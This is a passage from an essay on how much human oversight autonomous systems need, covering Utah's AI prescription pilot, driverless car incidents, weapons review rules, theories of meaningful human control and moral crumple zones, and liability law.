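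The directive exempts some weapons from this senior review, including certain operator-supervised defences that intercept sudden or very large attacks on bases and ships. A person may have too little time to approve each interception, so officers have to exercise most of the judgement earlier, when they decide where to use the weapon and when to switch it on. Commanders and operators must still act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

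This puts the directive closer to the UN driving rules than its wording suggests. Both let a machine act without a human approving each decision, and both rely on testing and prior review. But under the directive, a commander is also expected to make a judgement about a particular operation, while a taxi company can approve its cars for a whole city and then let them make millions of trips.

### Utah's staged withdrawal of doctors

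Utah is trying a more gradual way to reduce human oversight. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026).

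The early stages provide some evidence for the later ones. Suppose each patient receives one prescription and the doctors find no errors. By the 3/n bound, the error rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. These limits assume the doctors notice every error. If they notice only half, the limits double to 6% and 1.2%.

The weekly sample gives much slower feedback. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, a doctor checks 20 of them, and a software update causes an error in 1% of cases. The doctor would have to check 100 prescriptions, on average, to come across one error. That would take five weeks, by which time about 50 patients would have received a faulty prescription.

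This schedule may be acceptable because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A patient can usually stop using an unsuitable cream before it does lasting damage, so a doctor can still help after the AI's decision. The same schedule would be much riskier for drugs that can kill with a single wrong dose. It would also be too short for driverless cars, since 500 trips without a crash provide almost no evidence about the rate of fatal crashes.

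### Whether control requires someone at the controls

Some philosophers and lawyers would object to letting a machine act without human control, even if it made fewer errors than people. They believe a serious decision should reflect human reasons, and that somebody should be answerable for it.

The best-known philosophical account is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. They start from a theory of moral responsibility in which a person controls an action if it comes from a decision-making process that responds to reasons and the person accepts as their own. They adapt this theory into two conditions for machines.

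- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace the outcome to at least one person in the design or use of the system who understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to watch the system. The school bus incidents in Austin help show why. In autumn 2025, the cars failed the tracking condition because they responded to a good reason, to avoid blocking a bus, but not to the much stronger reason to protect the children around it. In January 2026, a remote assistant was involved, but the car still did not respond to the right reason.

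A car that reliably stayed stopped for the children could meet the tracking condition without any help. Meeting the tracing condition as well may be harder in a large company. An engineer may understand what an update could do but have no authority over its release, while the executive who approves it may not understand it. If no single person has both the knowledge and the responsibility, the company fails the condition even if its records are complete.

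Newer driving software could make tracing even harder. Japan warned the UN group in October that when one AI model does all the driving, investigators may struggle to reproduce its decisions or find the root cause of an accident. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions, the manufacturer would then have reason to change the design as well as keep better records.

The tracking condition also leaves open the difficult question of whose reasons should count. A passenger may want to arrive quickly, a pedestrian may want more time to cross, and the operator may want to complete more trips. Engineers have to decide how the car should weigh these interests, and the account doesn't settle how.

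### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that keeping a person in the system can make the assignment of responsibility less fair. She compares the human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led operators to think it was closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Elish argues that accounts of the accident put too much weight on the operators' mistakes and too little on the equipment that misled them.

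The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe had a similar result in court. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The car's operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The operator was partly at fault for the death, but Uber's decisions also contributed to it, so the operator may still have carried more than a fair share of the blame.

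The early headline blaming human error for the January incident in Austin suggests that remote assistants could easily end up in the same position. To judge the assistant fairly, investigators would need to know whether the company had measured how often its staff got such questions wrong.

### Oversight rules as cover for flawed systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that required or encouraged human oversight. He argued that people often can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make matters worse by making faulty systems seem legitimate. An agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, even if the official hardly ever disagrees with the algorithm.

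Suppose a benefits agency uses software that wrongly flags 200 out of every 10,000 claimants for fraud. If officials review every flag and correct 10% of the mistakes, they spare 20 people a false accusation, but 180 still face one. A court or parliament may also have accepted the software only because officials review its flags.

Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. Unlike replacing the official with better software, this process could lead the agency to use no software at all.

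The same criticism applies to technical substitutes for oversight. A safety case with thousands of simulated tests can also make a weak system look trustworthy, especially if few people outside the company can read it. Green's demand for evidence should therefore apply to both human oversight and its technical substitutes. The operator of a driverless fleet should have to show that its simulations predict real failures, and a company that relies on remote assistants should have to show that they prevent more harm than they cause.

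### How someone can answer without watching

The law can hold a company responsible for harm without requiring anyone to watch the machine. A food manufacturer may have to compensate people its product poisons, even if no employee saw the contaminated jar. Philosophers such as Andreas Matthias have worried about a "responsibility gap" when a learning machine causes harm that nobody could have predicted. Strict liability can partly fill this gap by letting victims get compensation without proving that anyone was careless.

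Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every self-driving vehicle to have an authorised company that is responsible for how it drives. A person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. An earlier act requires insurers to compensate victims of crashes caused by an insured self-driving car. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

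The manufacturer also has more power to prevent harm, which is another reason to hold it responsible. If a fault causes 20 injury crashes a year and the manufacturer pays $1 million in compensation for each, eliminating the fault would save it $20 million a year. Fining a remote assistant after one of the crashes would not remove the fault from the other cars.

Under this arrangement, a company may find it cheaper to pay for crashes than to prevent them, or may go bankrupt before it has paid. Responsibility can also be hard to divide when one company makes the driving system, another builds the car and a third runs the taxi service. The UK warned that legal responsibility could be unclear if authorities approve a driving system separately from the vehicle, and the European Commission has proposed that the UN rules split duties between manufacturers and operators.

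Victims and regulators also need evidence. The UN requirement to record driving data would help only if people outside the company can obtain and interpret the records. While Waymo withheld the number of its cars that had stalled in the power cut, regulators knew which company was responsible but couldn't fully assess what it had done.

Money and records are also not enough when people have a right to be heard. If software wrongly refuses someone asylum, that person needs an official who will listen to their objection and can change the decision. Compensation after deportation would be a poor substitute. For similar reasons, many opponents of autonomous weapons believe a person should decide whether to kill another person, even if a machine would choose targets more accurately.

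A taxi passenger needs this kind of oversight less. They want the car to stop for the fire hose, and if it doesn't, they want someone to explain why, pay for the injury and correct the fault. A company can do all of that even if nobody was watching the junction.
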